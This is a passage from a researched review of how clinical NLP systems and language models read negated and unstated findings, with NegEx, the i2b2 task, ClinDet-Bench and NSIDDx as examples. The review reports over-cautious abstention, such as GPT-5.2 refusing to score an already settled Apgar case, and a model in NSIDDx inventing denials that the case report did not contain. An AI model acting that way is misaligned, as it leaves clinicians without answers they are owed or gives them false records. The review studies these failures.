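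Even with many more negated concepts, this version would probably have made little difference. In RedPajama, "drooping eyelid" appears near 347 of 172,022 mentions of myasthenia gravis (about 0.2%) and 3 of 58,044 mentions of polymyositis (about 0.005%), so a drooping eyelid favors myasthenia gravis by 39 to 1. The phrase is missing near 99.8% and 99.995% of mentions, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.998, which is almost no evidence. Yet a drooping eyelid is one of the most common signs of myasthenia gravis. Counts of this kind can show which disease a finding suggests, but they severely underestimate sensitivity, which determines how much an absence should count.

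The comparison also involves small, old models. Leading models now answer more than 90% of MedQA questions correctly, so a program that gets fewer than half right cannot account for their performance. They may use absent findings on the questions that the program misses, or they may just have learned more about the findings that are present. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to find the MedQA questions in which a denial distinguishes the correct answer from a wrong one, and then alter the denial.

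## Reading negation in clinical text

A model that gives a denial no weight may have judged it unimportant, or it may have misread "no fever" as fever. Researchers have tested the reading step separately from diagnosis for more than twenty years. In the standard task, a program receives a note and a finding that the note mentions, and has to decide what the note says about it. For pneumonia, the answers might be:

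| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Present | The X-ray confirms pneumonia. |
| Absent | There is no evidence of pneumonia. |
| Possible | This could be pneumonia or bronchitis. |
| Hypothetical | Come back if you develop signs of pneumonia. |
| Past | He had pneumonia in 2019. |
| Someone else | His father died of pneumonia. |

A search for the word "pneumonia" would return all six patients, though only the first certainly has it now.

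### NegEx: a phrase and five words

Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, introduced NegEx, a program that decides whether a finding is absent by looking at the few words around it. They were betting that doctors deny findings in a small number of stock phrases, so that a program would not need to understand grammar. NegEx takes one sentence at a time:

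1. It removes the punctuation and marks every finding or disease that appears in a standard medical vocabulary.
2. It sets aside pseudo-negations, which contain a negative word but do not deny the finding, such as "not certain if" or "gram negative" (a type of bacteria).
3. It looks for a true negation phrase, such as "no", "denies" or "without".
4. It labels a finding absent if no more than five words separate it from the phrase. Most phrases act on findings that follow them, but a few, such as "unlikely", act on findings that come before.

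Three sentences about edema, a swelling caused by fluid, show how this works.

*Extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema.* Three words stand between "no" and "edema", so NegEx labels the edema absent, which is correct.

The sentence "There was no increase in her edema" also has only three words between "no" and "edema", but the patient has edema. By 2007 the list of pseudo-negations included "no increase", so the program ignores that "no" and correctly treats the edema as present.

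In *No cyanosis and positive edema*, three words again separate "no" from "edema", and nothing in the phrase matches the list of pseudo-negations. So NegEx labels the edema absent, although the doctor recorded it as present. Chapman and colleagues list this polarity error among the program's mistakes.

They tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients, with 1,235 findings that physicians had labeled. Two measures describe the result. Recall is the share of the truly absent findings that the program labels absent, and precision is the share of its "absent" labels that are right. NegEx had a recall of 78% and a precision of 84%. The F1 score combines the two:

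F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

NegEx has an F1 of 0.81. An older program at the same university treated everything from the negation phrase to the end of the sentence as absent. It had a recall of 88% but a precision of only 68%, for an F1 of 0.77. NegEx's five-word limit prevented many findings from being wrongly marked absent, but it also cut off the ends of the long lists in which doctors often record absent findings.

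Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the absent findings that NegEx correctly identified. NegEx had much more trouble with "not", where its precision was 58%. "We did not detect an infection" and "We did not treat the infection" have the same structure, but the patient in the second sentence has an infection. To distinguish them, a program has to use the meanings of "detect" and "treat".

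### ConText and the i2b2 task

NegEx labelled conditions only as absent or not absent. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) used the same method to decide also whether a condition was past or hypothetical and whether it belonged to someone else. For example, "mother" assigns a disease to another person, and "return if" marks a fever as hypothetical. ConText dropped NegEx's five-word limit and applied each such phrase to the rest of the sentence, unless a termination term came first. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", the word "but" ends the denial, so dizziness is still labelled as present.

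On 90 emergency department reports, ConText had 97% recall and 97% precision on negation. Almost half of the 1,620 conditions in these reports were negated. The score slightly overstates how well the rules work, because the program covered only 55 different conditions and an earlier step had already translated some of the difficult wording, such as "afebrile" for "no fever". ConText was less accurate on past conditions, with 67% recall and 74% precision. The phrase "history of" can refer to years of lung disease or a few days of a blocked nose.

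In 2010 the i2b2/VA challenge, a competition on American hospital records, gave many research teams the same notes and labels. It added the labels "possible" and "conditional" (for symptoms that occur only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on the stairs), but had no separate label for past problems. Nearly all of the best entries used machine learning. These teams trained a classifier, which learns from labeled examples how much each clue should count, instead of writing a rule for each phrase.

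Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, in *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, describe one such entry, from the research organization MITRE. Its clues included the words on either side of the finding, the section of the note, and the output of hand-written rules. The classifier gives each clue a weight for each label and adds up the weights of the clues it finds. If s(label) is that sum, then

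P(label) = exp(s(label)) / sum of exp(s) over all six labels

A rule such as "no" plus five words either applies or doesn't, but here it is one clue that others can outweigh. The surrounding words alone gave an overall F1 of 0.910, and using all the clues raised it to 0.934. Since 70% of the findings in the test were present, a program that labeled everything "present" would have scored 0.70.

The F1 was 0.94 for absent findings, 0.63 for possible ones and 0.42 for conditional ones. MITRE's system mislabeled absent findings as present (264 of 3,609, or 7.3%) more often than present findings as absent (121 of 13,025, or 0.9%). In 156 of those 264 cases, it had detected a negation but had not given it enough weight. Present findings were by far the most common in the training notes, so the classifier needed strong evidence to choose any other label.

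The component that worked out how far each negation extends raised the score only from 0.9287 to 0.9298. Clark and colleagues suspect it helped so little because they had trained it on radiology reports, which differ from hospital notes. *Negation's Not Solved* (2014) describes a more general problem, that developers can tune a system to one collection of notes without making it work on others. This is hard to detect because privacy rules leave few public collections for testing.

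### How language models do on clinical notes

The i2b2 notes are still a standard test. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare rules, commercial services and language models. The team fine-tuned two of the models, BioBERT (a small language model for biomedical text) and Llama 3.1 8B (a general model from Meta), by training them further on labeled i2b2 notes. GPT-4o received only instructions and an example.

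| Method | Absent | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.972 | 0.787 |
| NegEx | 0.897 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.692 |
| Amazon's medical text service | 0.788 | 0.659 |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o scored about the same as NegEx, a list of phrases from 2001, but the comparison isn't quite fair to either. The NegEx score covers only the 76% of absent findings that its vocabulary matched at least in part. The license for the i2b2 data forbids sending the notes to a cloud service, so the team gave GPT-4o altered notes in which they had replaced medical terms as well as personal details. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells the software that did best. Still, the gap between GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models is large enough to suggest that labeled examples from the same kind of note help a good deal.

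Hedged language is still difficult to label correctly. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of answering questions from hospital records, includes a program that labels each mention of a finding. On a sample of mentions from 43 patients, the program had a precision of 98% and a recall of 96% for absent findings. Of its 20 errors, 11 were findings that physicians read as present but the program labeled "possible" because of nearby words such as "likely" or "concerning for".

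Of the 3,943 clinical facts in the same records, 442 (11.2%) were labeled absent and another 176 possible, past, conditional or hypothetical. Software that ignores these labels and treats every fact as present would be right about 84.3% of the facts but wrong about every absent finding. Keeping the labels improved answers to questions about negation, uncertainty, conditions and family history by an average of 16 percentage points.

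Results outside English depend on the model. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* compared three systems on German emergency notes. A fine-tuned model from the same family as BioBERT did well on symptoms and on negation. GLiNER, which extracts terms without further training, found symptoms acceptably but was unreliable on negation, and a Mistral model did much worse on both. German can make negation harder to spot because "nicht" often comes at the end of a clause, far from the symptom.

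A language model can also handle only the negation step. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* describes a rule-based system that searched notes for complications of a disease. The researchers tested it with no negation check, with rules from the program medspaCy, and with a language model that decided whether each mention was negated. The language model missed the fewest real complications and still kept most of the correct results.

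### Finding the finding

In the i2b2 comparison, the models were told which finding to judge. In practice, software first has to locate the findings in the text, which is often the weaker step. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using real clinical text. Without examples in the prompt, the best score was 87.6 out of 100 for deciding whether one statement follows from another and 69.5 for sorting texts into categories, but only 46.2 for picking out terms such as symptoms. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped 51 of the 52 models, while asking them to reason step by step rarely helped.

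Nineteen of the *BRIDGE* tasks come from online consultations between patients and doctors. Conversation adds a difficulty that notes mostly avoid, because the finding and its denial are often in different sentences:

- "Any fever or chills?"
- "Not since Tuesday."

When a doctor asks about fever and the patient answers "not since Tuesday," the symptom and the negation are in different sentences. NegEx processes each sentence on its own, so it would find nothing to negate. A language model can process both sentences together, but it still has to classify the fever as absent or past. The overall *BRIDGE* score doesn't separate errors on such cases from other errors.

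Scores also fall when a model has to judge a whole note. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 380 notes from two American institutions, asking whether patients had each of 29 conditions. The best F1 scores were only about 0.72. GPT-4 had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%, so it missed many conditions but was usually right when it reported one. Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 70% and a recall of 76%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

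These figures are weak evidence of how well models read negation in particular. Sometimes the condition isn't named in the note, and the model must infer it from a drug or a laboratory value. The answer key also has only "yes" and "no", so a condition the doctor never mentioned gets the same label as one the doctor explicitly ruled out, and a model can score well without distinguishing the two.

### Negation outside medicine

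Tests on general language gave researchers reason to doubt that language models understand "not" at all. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models sentences to complete, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and counted how often they made the sentence false with a word such as "painkiller". Larger models made this mistake more often than smaller ones. The mistake became much more common when the true statement came first ("Ibuprofen is a kind of medicine"), because the models tended to repeat what they had just read.

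The same models did no better than chance at telling synonyms from antonyms, and worse than chance on most tests of reasoning with negation. Only the newest models in the study, which had been trained to follow instructions, did better than chance on reasoning. The others, such as GPT-Neo and the original GPT-3, were trained only to predict text, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

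Newer models can still fail on simple negated questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, they checked whether its answer changed for the second. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

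The models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. This is odd, since someone who is sure that Madrid is Spain's capital should find it easy to avoid saying so. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of the smaller models to find out why, and found that "not" produces a similar internal signal in most questions. The signal weakens the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favor a stock alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still gives that answer. In one model, removing the signal brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

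It isn't clear how much of this carries over to clinical notes. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. Answering that question also requires the model to give an alternative, whereas "no hemoptysis" (no coughing up of blood) only requires it to register a fact. But a similar failure would matter in medicine if a strong association between a symptom and a disease could still affect the model's output after the patient denied the symptom.

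The same generation of models can answer without error when the task defines "not". In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated 120 small sets of rules, such as "b is true if c is not true", and asked models whether a conclusion followed. They told the models which of four formal readings of "not" to use. Under one reading, anything that the rules cannot prove is false. Under another, some statements are undefined, neither true nor false. The four readings often give different answers, and the researchers used logic software to find the correct answer under each.

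Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every question right. Three older open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading, and often changed their answers when the rules were reordered. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect except on the reading that allows "undefined", where it scored 81%. It typically identified a statement as undefined but then treated it as false. A clinical model that did this would treat an unknown finding as absent.

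*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". Clinical notes use both forms, as in "nontender" and "not tender", so a test that contains only one form can give the wrong impression of a model.

### How a polarity error spreads

If a program records "no hemoptysis" as "hemoptysis", software that uses this record to estimate the probability of a disease will multiply the odds by the positive likelihood ratio instead of the negative one. The odds will then be too high by a factor of LR+ divided by LR−, which is the finding's diagnostic odds ratio. This factor is about 12 for both invented findings in the earlier table, one sensitive and one specific. From a pretest probability of 20%, the error gives 28% instead of 3% for the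 sensitive finding, and 71% instead of 17% for the specific one. If the program had missed the specific finding altogether, the probability would have stayed at 20%, close to the correct 17%.

Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, found errors of this kind in a working system. NSIDDx is a research prototype that suggests diagnoses on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. A language model first summarizes the case and lists the symptoms as present or denied. The software then matches each one to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalog of signs and symptoms, and compares the patient with the profile of each disease. A symptom counts as +1 if it is present, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if the record doesn't mention it. For a disease whose profile lists only symptoms that patients are expected to have,

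score = (expected symptoms present − expected symptoms denied) / number of expected symptoms

If a disease has ten expected symptoms and the patient has four of them and denies a fifth, hemoptysis, the score is (4 − 1)/10, or 0.3. If the software drops the denial, the score is 0.4. If it enters hemoptysis as present, the score is 0.5, an error twice as large.

In tests on 750 published case reports, Singh found 26 cases in which the software had matched a denied symptom to an affirmative term and counted it as evidence for a disease. It matched denied hemoptysis to hemoptysis, denied pain to "pain insensitivity" (a rare condition in which people cannot feel pain), and "no remarkable family history" to hereditary fructose intolerance. Singh doesn't report how many denials the software processed, so the error rate is unknown.

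The cause lies in how the software looks up terms. When it finds no exact match, it compares meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of text so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each text gets only two numbers, a large one for its subject and a small one for whether that subject is affirmed or denied. "Hemoptysis" might be (1, 0.2) and "denied hemoptysis" (1, −0.2). Their similarity is 0.96/1.04, or 0.92, well above the 0.7 that NSIDDx requires for a match. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two phrases about the same symptom are still close even when their meanings are opposite. The catalog also makes mistaken matches likely because it consists mostly of abnormalities. It has an entry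 for hemoptysis but none for its absence, so the nearest entry to a denial is often the symptom that the patient denied.

An explicit polarity field prevents this. The software removes "denied" before the search, looks up only "hemoptysis", and stores the result as two separate entries:

finding: hemoptysis
status: absent

The software has to set the status field before the similarity search and carry it through every later step. The search then only identifies which finding the text is about and can't change the finding's status. NSIDDx already had a code for denied symptoms, but the code didn't help in the 26 cases because the match had turned the denied symptoms into positive evidence before scoring.

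A polarity field is useful only if its entries are accurate. One of Singh's cases is a 64-year-old woman with sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs and other organs. The language model listed seven symptoms as absent, including cough, fever and weight loss, but only palpitations were explicitly denied in the case report. The model had added the other six. Sarcoidosis scored −0.024, although the model had ranked it first among its diagnoses. When a researcher deleted the six unsupported denials, the score rose to 0.073, and adding an enlarged spleen that the software had missed raised it to 0.098. These scores are consistent with net counts of −1, 3 and 4 in a profile of 41 expected findings.

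### What a high extraction score leaves untested

The fine-tuned version of BioBERT labels absent findings almost perfectly, but it outputs only labels, so it cannot diagnose. A language model could label findings equally well and still fail to use them in diagnosis. Given "no fever, no cough, no sweating", it would get full marks for labeling all three findings as absent, whether or not it then lowered the probability of pneumonia.

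Extraction scores also count every finding equally. Misreading "no rash" lowers the score as much as misreading "no estrogen", although the second mistake can change whether a patient passes PERC. An F1 of 0.97 therefore doesn't show whether a system's few errors were on trivial findings or on ones that decide the case.

Some systems discard absent findings after identifying them. The system for German emergency notes excludes negated symptoms from all further analysis. This keeps a denied symptom from being counted as present, but it also makes every pertinent negative indistinguishable from a finding the note never mentioned.

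In NSIDDx, the diagnoses appeared to depend little on extraction. The software extracted no findings in 12 of 500 randomly sampled cases. In 10 of those 12, the language model, which also had the written summary, still included the correct diagnosis among its five suggestions, by a lenient measure of agreement. It did so in 75% of cases with ten or more extracted findings. Twelve cases are too few to show that extraction makes no difference, but they do show that a model can reach the right diagnosis without the list of extracted findings, including the absent ones.

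## Telling an absent finding from an unstated one when applying criteria

When a language model records a finding as absent though nobody reported it absent, as the one in NSIDDx did, it can lower the correct diagnosis's score by a few points. In a rule with a cutoff, the same mistake can change what happens to the patient. If a program applying PERC records "no" for estrogen use when the notes don't mention it, a woman could go home without a blood test.

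### When silence is evidence of absence

Doctors often read silence as absence, and they are often right. How much silence should count depends on what the writer of the record tends to write down. Let r₁ be the chance that a doctor records a finding when the patient has it, and r₀ the chance that the doctor records its absence when the patient does not. If the record is silent, the odds that the patient has the finding change by a factor of

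LR(silence) = (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀)

The earlier estimates for tenderness in the Dutch children with abdominal pain give a ratio of 0.115/0.532, or about 0.22, so when tenderness was unstated, its probability fell from 44% to about 14%. If nobody checked for a finding, the ratio is 1.

A test that nobody ordered can be informative too, since doctors order troponin mainly when they suspect heart damage. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) describes critical-care records with some tests marked "Not measured". In one sample response, a language model took missing blood counts and a missing oxygen reading as a possible sign that the patient was stable. That guess is reasonable if doctors are watching the patient closely, but not if the sample was lost.

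When patients describe their own symptoms, not mentioning a symptom is much weaker evidence that it is absent. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. A headache that reaches full strength within seconds can mean bleeding around the brain, but she may not know that this matters, and nobody has asked her about it. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers cut the patient's history to 20% of its original content. The model flagged that it could not yet decide in only 13.8% of cases, compared with 5.2% with the complete history.

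Occasionally, a finding's omission from a record proves that it was absent. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, say this requires a source that is complete and covers everything in question. A hospital's full list of operations can show that a patient had no surgery there in the past four weeks. But PERC's surgery item includes operations performed at any hospital, so it remains unknown.

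### ClinDet-Bench: settled and open cases

A missing item doesn't always matter. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested whether language models can tell when it does. They chose 16 scoring systems that doctors use widely and that have a clear threshold, including the Centor score for sore throats and the Apgar score for newborns. For each case, they worked out the lowest total the patient could have, S_min, and the highest, S_max, given what the description leaves out. With a threshold of T,

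the case is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

the case is open if S_min < T ≤ S_max

Their worked example is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It is not a diagnostic score, but it combines findings in the same way as one. A total of 2 or more means high risk. All three of the example patients are 65-year-old men with palpitations, atrial fibrillation and a blood pressure of 132/76:

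| Item | Points | Complete case | Settled case | Open case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | No: 0 | Not stated: 0–1 | Not stated: 0–1 |
| Hypertension | 1 | Yes: 1 | Not stated: 0–1 | Not stated: 0–1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | No: 0 | Not stated: 0–1 | Not stated: 0–1 |
| Earlier stroke or brief stroke-like attack | 2 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 | Not stated: 0 or 2 |
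| Possible total | | 3 | 2–5 | 0–5 |
| Correct answer | | Met | Met | Unable to determine |

The second man's stroke gives him 2 points, so he is at high risk whatever the missing answers are. (The paper lists his range as 3–5, but its point values give 2–5. He is at high risk with either range.) The third man could have any total from 0 to 5. His blood pressure on the day isn't enough to score the hypertension item, because he may be taking tablets for hypertension.

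A physician with ten years of experience wrote and checked 94 cases. Of these, 32 were complete, 30 were incomplete but still had enough information to decide, and 32 had too little. Eight models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Watanabe and colleagues first asked each model to explain every scoring system and then tested it only on those it explained correctly, 88% on average, so wrong answers probably don't happen because a model doesn't know the scoring system.

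The models got between 93% and 100% of cases right when they had complete information. The table shows their accuracy on the incomplete cases with a plain prompt and with a cautious one.

| Model | Settled, plain | Open, plain | Settled, cautious | Open, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| o3-pro | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
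| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The only correct answer to an open case is "Unable to determine", so every error on one is a premature judgment. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer to 25 of its 28 open cases and did worse than GPT-4o, a much older model from the same company. But each model saw only 21 to 32 cases of each type, so a single case changes a score by 3 to 5 percentage points.

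### How models fill the gaps

Watanabe and colleagues classified the errors that models made when told to think step by step, because those responses show some reasoning. Of 125 errors, 102 occurred because the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item, which statisticians call imputation. In another 18, the model treated the missing item as decisive and either declined to answer or chose the more severe answer as a precaution.

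In one of the imputation errors, Gemini 3 Pro assessed a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and the disease is classed as severe if three are abnormal. Four items were normal and four blood results were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. The model listed the missing results and noted that three would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It called this unlikely, given the other results, and answered "Not met".

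So the model had identified the missing results but assumed they were normal, although four routine blood tests would show whether the patient met the criterion. The assumption is reasonable as a guess. If each of the four results independently had a 20% chance of being abnormal, the chance of three or more abnormal results would be under 3%. At 50% each, it would be 31%, and abnormal results in a sick patient tend to occur together, which would raise the chance further.

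GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake on a newborn who was pink, had a heart rate of 110, cried vigorously and breathed irregularly. It declined to answer because the case didn't state the baby's muscle tone. But the other findings already give 7 points on the Apgar score, which is enough for "Normal", and muscle tone can only add points.

The open cases may hold models to a stricter standard than reading everyday notes requires. A reader of such notes who assumed that an unmentioned stroke never happened would usually be right, and a model trained on them may have learned to do the same. The prompts didn't say how to treat unmentioned findings, but "Unable to determine" was one of the three options, which is a strong hint that some cases could not be decided. Watanabe and colleagues didn't test doctors, reasoning that the answers follow from arithmetic and a perfect score is possible in theory,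 but some doctors would probably fill in gaps too.

### What cautious prompts change

The cautious prompt warned that the user would go to prison for any mistakes and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure. The published accuracies and case counts make it possible to add up the errors of all eight models:

| Prompt | Wrong on open cases (of 226) | Wrong on settled cases (of 214) |
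|---|---|---|
| Plain | 126 (56%) | 24 (11%) |
| Step by step | 102 (45%) | 21 (10%) |
| Step by step, cautious | 82 (36%) | 29 (14%) |

Adding the warning to the step-by-step prompt removed 20 premature judgments but added 8 errors on settled cases, where the information was sufficient. Among the 24 combinations of model and prompt, those that did better on open cases tended to do worse on settled ones (rank correlation −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models change how often they abstain overall rather than identify which cases are open, and that reducing one kind of error inevitably increases the other.

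Reducing errors on open cases does not always increase errors on settled ones. Step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced both. Switching from the plain to the cautious prompt lowered accuracy on settled cases only for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.43 to 0.67 on open cases while getting every settled case right. Even with the cautious prompt, though, more than a third of the eight models' combined answers to open cases were definite.

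Asking the models to check their own work did not help. In a separate session, each model received its earlier answer and marked it correct or incorrect. Keeping only the step-by-step answers that Claude Opus 4.5 marked correct lowered its accuracy on open cases from 60% to 40%, because it marked more of its correct abstentions incorrect than of its premature judgments.

Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of questions about something missing from a record, in five fields, including drug contraindications. Both questions in a pair list the same facts, but the source covers the whole question in only one of them. The correct answer is "no" for that one and "unknown" for the other. Without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered "no" to 41% of the "unknown" questions, Qwen3.5-9B to 37% and Gemma-4-12B to 76%. Telling the models this rule and asking them to reason step by step cut these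 rates to 12%, 28% and 25%.

Most of the remaining errors were on records that the model had to identify as incomplete from the type of source, such as a page of search results rather than an official index. Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the three models identified only 7–22% of these records as incomplete, although they got over 90% of the matching complete ones right. Clinical notes are usually like these incomplete records, because doctors rarely write that a list of symptoms is incomplete.

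The models did much better on real drug labels, whose sections have clear headings and boundaries. With the same prompt, all three always answered "unknown" when given only one subsection of the warnings, and correctly answered "no" at least 95% of the time when given the whole section.

### A newer model that can ask

Vera Zúñiga's *Unknown is not normal* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a similar problem, using 1,200 invented emergency patients and six clinical calculators, including PERC and the HEART score for chest pain. Half of the notes did not contain enough information to determine the result. The model received the note and a list of the calculator's inputs. It could then question a simulated clinician, run the calculator or answer.

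Opus 5.5 put 99.6% of patients in the right category and answered too early in 0.2% of cases. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or didn't know, accuracy fell to 83.5% and the share of early answers rose to 2.7%. Both early-answer rates are far below those in *ClinDet-Bench*, but the tasks differ. Here, the list of inputs made any missing input easy to spot, and the model could ask for it, while the earlier models could only decline to answer.

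The study also measured what happens when software treats every missing input as normal. Vera Zúñiga had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 read each note and mark every input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated the range of possible scores, as in ClinDet-Bench, and prompted only for inputs that could change the category. For example, a patient with 2 known HEART points and no troponin result could end up with 2 to 4 points. Only scores up to 3 are low risk, so the code prompts for the troponin result. A patient with 0 known points is at low risk whatever the result, so the code doesn't prompt for it.

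| | Unknown kept as unknown | Missing treated as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Answered too early | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Risk category too low | 0.1% | 8.5% |

Treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category for nine patients in ten, because most missing findings were normal. For example, only 3% of the simulated PERC patients coughed up blood. But nearly all of the errors were dangerous, putting about one patient in twelve in a risk category that was too low. With the unreliable clinician, the two methods had almost the same overall accuracy (87.0% and 88.0%), but the method that assumed normal values rated 8.4% of patients too low, compared with 0.3% with the other method.

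To guard against invented absences, the reading step required Haiku to support every "present" or "absent" with an exact quotation, and the code changed the entry to "unknown" if the quotation was not in the note. This check would probably have caught at least some of the absences that the model in NSIDDx added. Haiku still marked an unmentioned input as absent about once in 45 cases. Qwen3.5-9B, a model that runs on a laptop, overlooked 17% of the stated absences but marked them as unknown, so the code asked about them and the final accuracy was 99.8%.

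A Claude model wrote the synthetic notes, which probably made them easier for Haiku to read. Vera Zúñiga therefore also examined 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of medical calculation. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. The share was 13% for HEART but 90% for PERC, probably because one positive item is enough to fail PERC. MedCalc-Bench counts unmentioned findings as absent or normal, so tuning a model to do well on it rewards an assumption that ClinDet-Bench counts as an error.

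### Following the steps of a guideline

Unlike a score with one threshold, many guidelines are a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees of yes-or-no questions. Each route through a tree to a conclusion is a pathway, and GPT-5.2 wrote a patient case to fit each of the 42,353 pathways. Every "no" on a pathway became a negative sentence in the case, so a model reading the case is told about these absences.

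The test set, MEGA-CDP, has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines. Sixteen models received the guideline and the case, and had to list their steps and give a conclusion. Another model then rated how well each step matched each step of the reference pathway, on a scale that Chen and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 1. A program aligned the two lists in order. If c is the rating of each of the K matched pairs, the cost of the pathway is

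cost = sum of (1 − c) / K

Suppose the reference includes pulse, estrogen and recent surgery, and the model covers pulse and surgery perfectly but skips estrogen. The three costs are 0, 1 and 0, so the pathway cost is 33%.

GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, 28%, but reached the right conclusion in only 63% of cases. Qwen3-235B was right most often, in 76% of cases, but had a cost of 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on both measures (32% cost, 75% accuracy). A model can therefore follow most of the steps and still reach the wrong conclusion, or reach the right one through different steps.

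Chen and colleagues do not score exclusion steps separately. In a pathway of median length, which has six steps, leaving one out raises the cost by at most about 17 points, whether the step is a minor detail or a condition that rules out the diagnosis. Two models with the same cost could therefore differ greatly in how often they miss an exclusion.

The prompts also allow a model to answer that the guideline doesn't apply, which is the correct answer for patients the guideline excludes, such as a child under a rule meant for adults. But Chen and colleagues built every case from a pathway that leads to a specific conclusion, and they don't report how often models answered "not applicable" or whether that answer was correct. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model would avoid applying a guideline to a patient it excludes.

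In a second version of the test, the model had to obtain the findings by asking a simulated patient one question at a time. Average accuracy fell from 65% to 25%. Some failures occurred because models did not keep to the required format. The simulated patient may have caused others, because it could answer only "Yes" or "No" and was told to make up a plausible answer when the case didn't contain one. An invented "Yes" could lead a model away from the reference conclusion even if it reasoned correctly.

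Scoring against a single pathway can also penalize valid reasoning. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, point out that several valid pathways can lead to the same decision. For example, a British and a Brazilian guideline take different steps to reach the same advice on troponin testing. The order of the eight PERC items does not affect the result, but the alignment would penalize a model for checking estrogen before pulse if the reference listed pulse first.

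Models do no better when they have to recall the guideline themselves. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested eight models on conversations based on 32,155 recommendations. The models identified 71–90% of the recommendations when a conversation contained them, but followed only 22–63% in their own replies. GPT-5 had the highest adherence. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so current ones may well do better.

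### Leaving the rules to a program

If a model can read a case but applies the rules unreliably, ordinary software can apply them instead. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system of this kind called MedDEx:

1. A language model reads the record and fills in a value for each condition in the guideline.
2. A program follows the guideline's branches and returns the permitted decision.
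3. The language model writes the answer within that decision.

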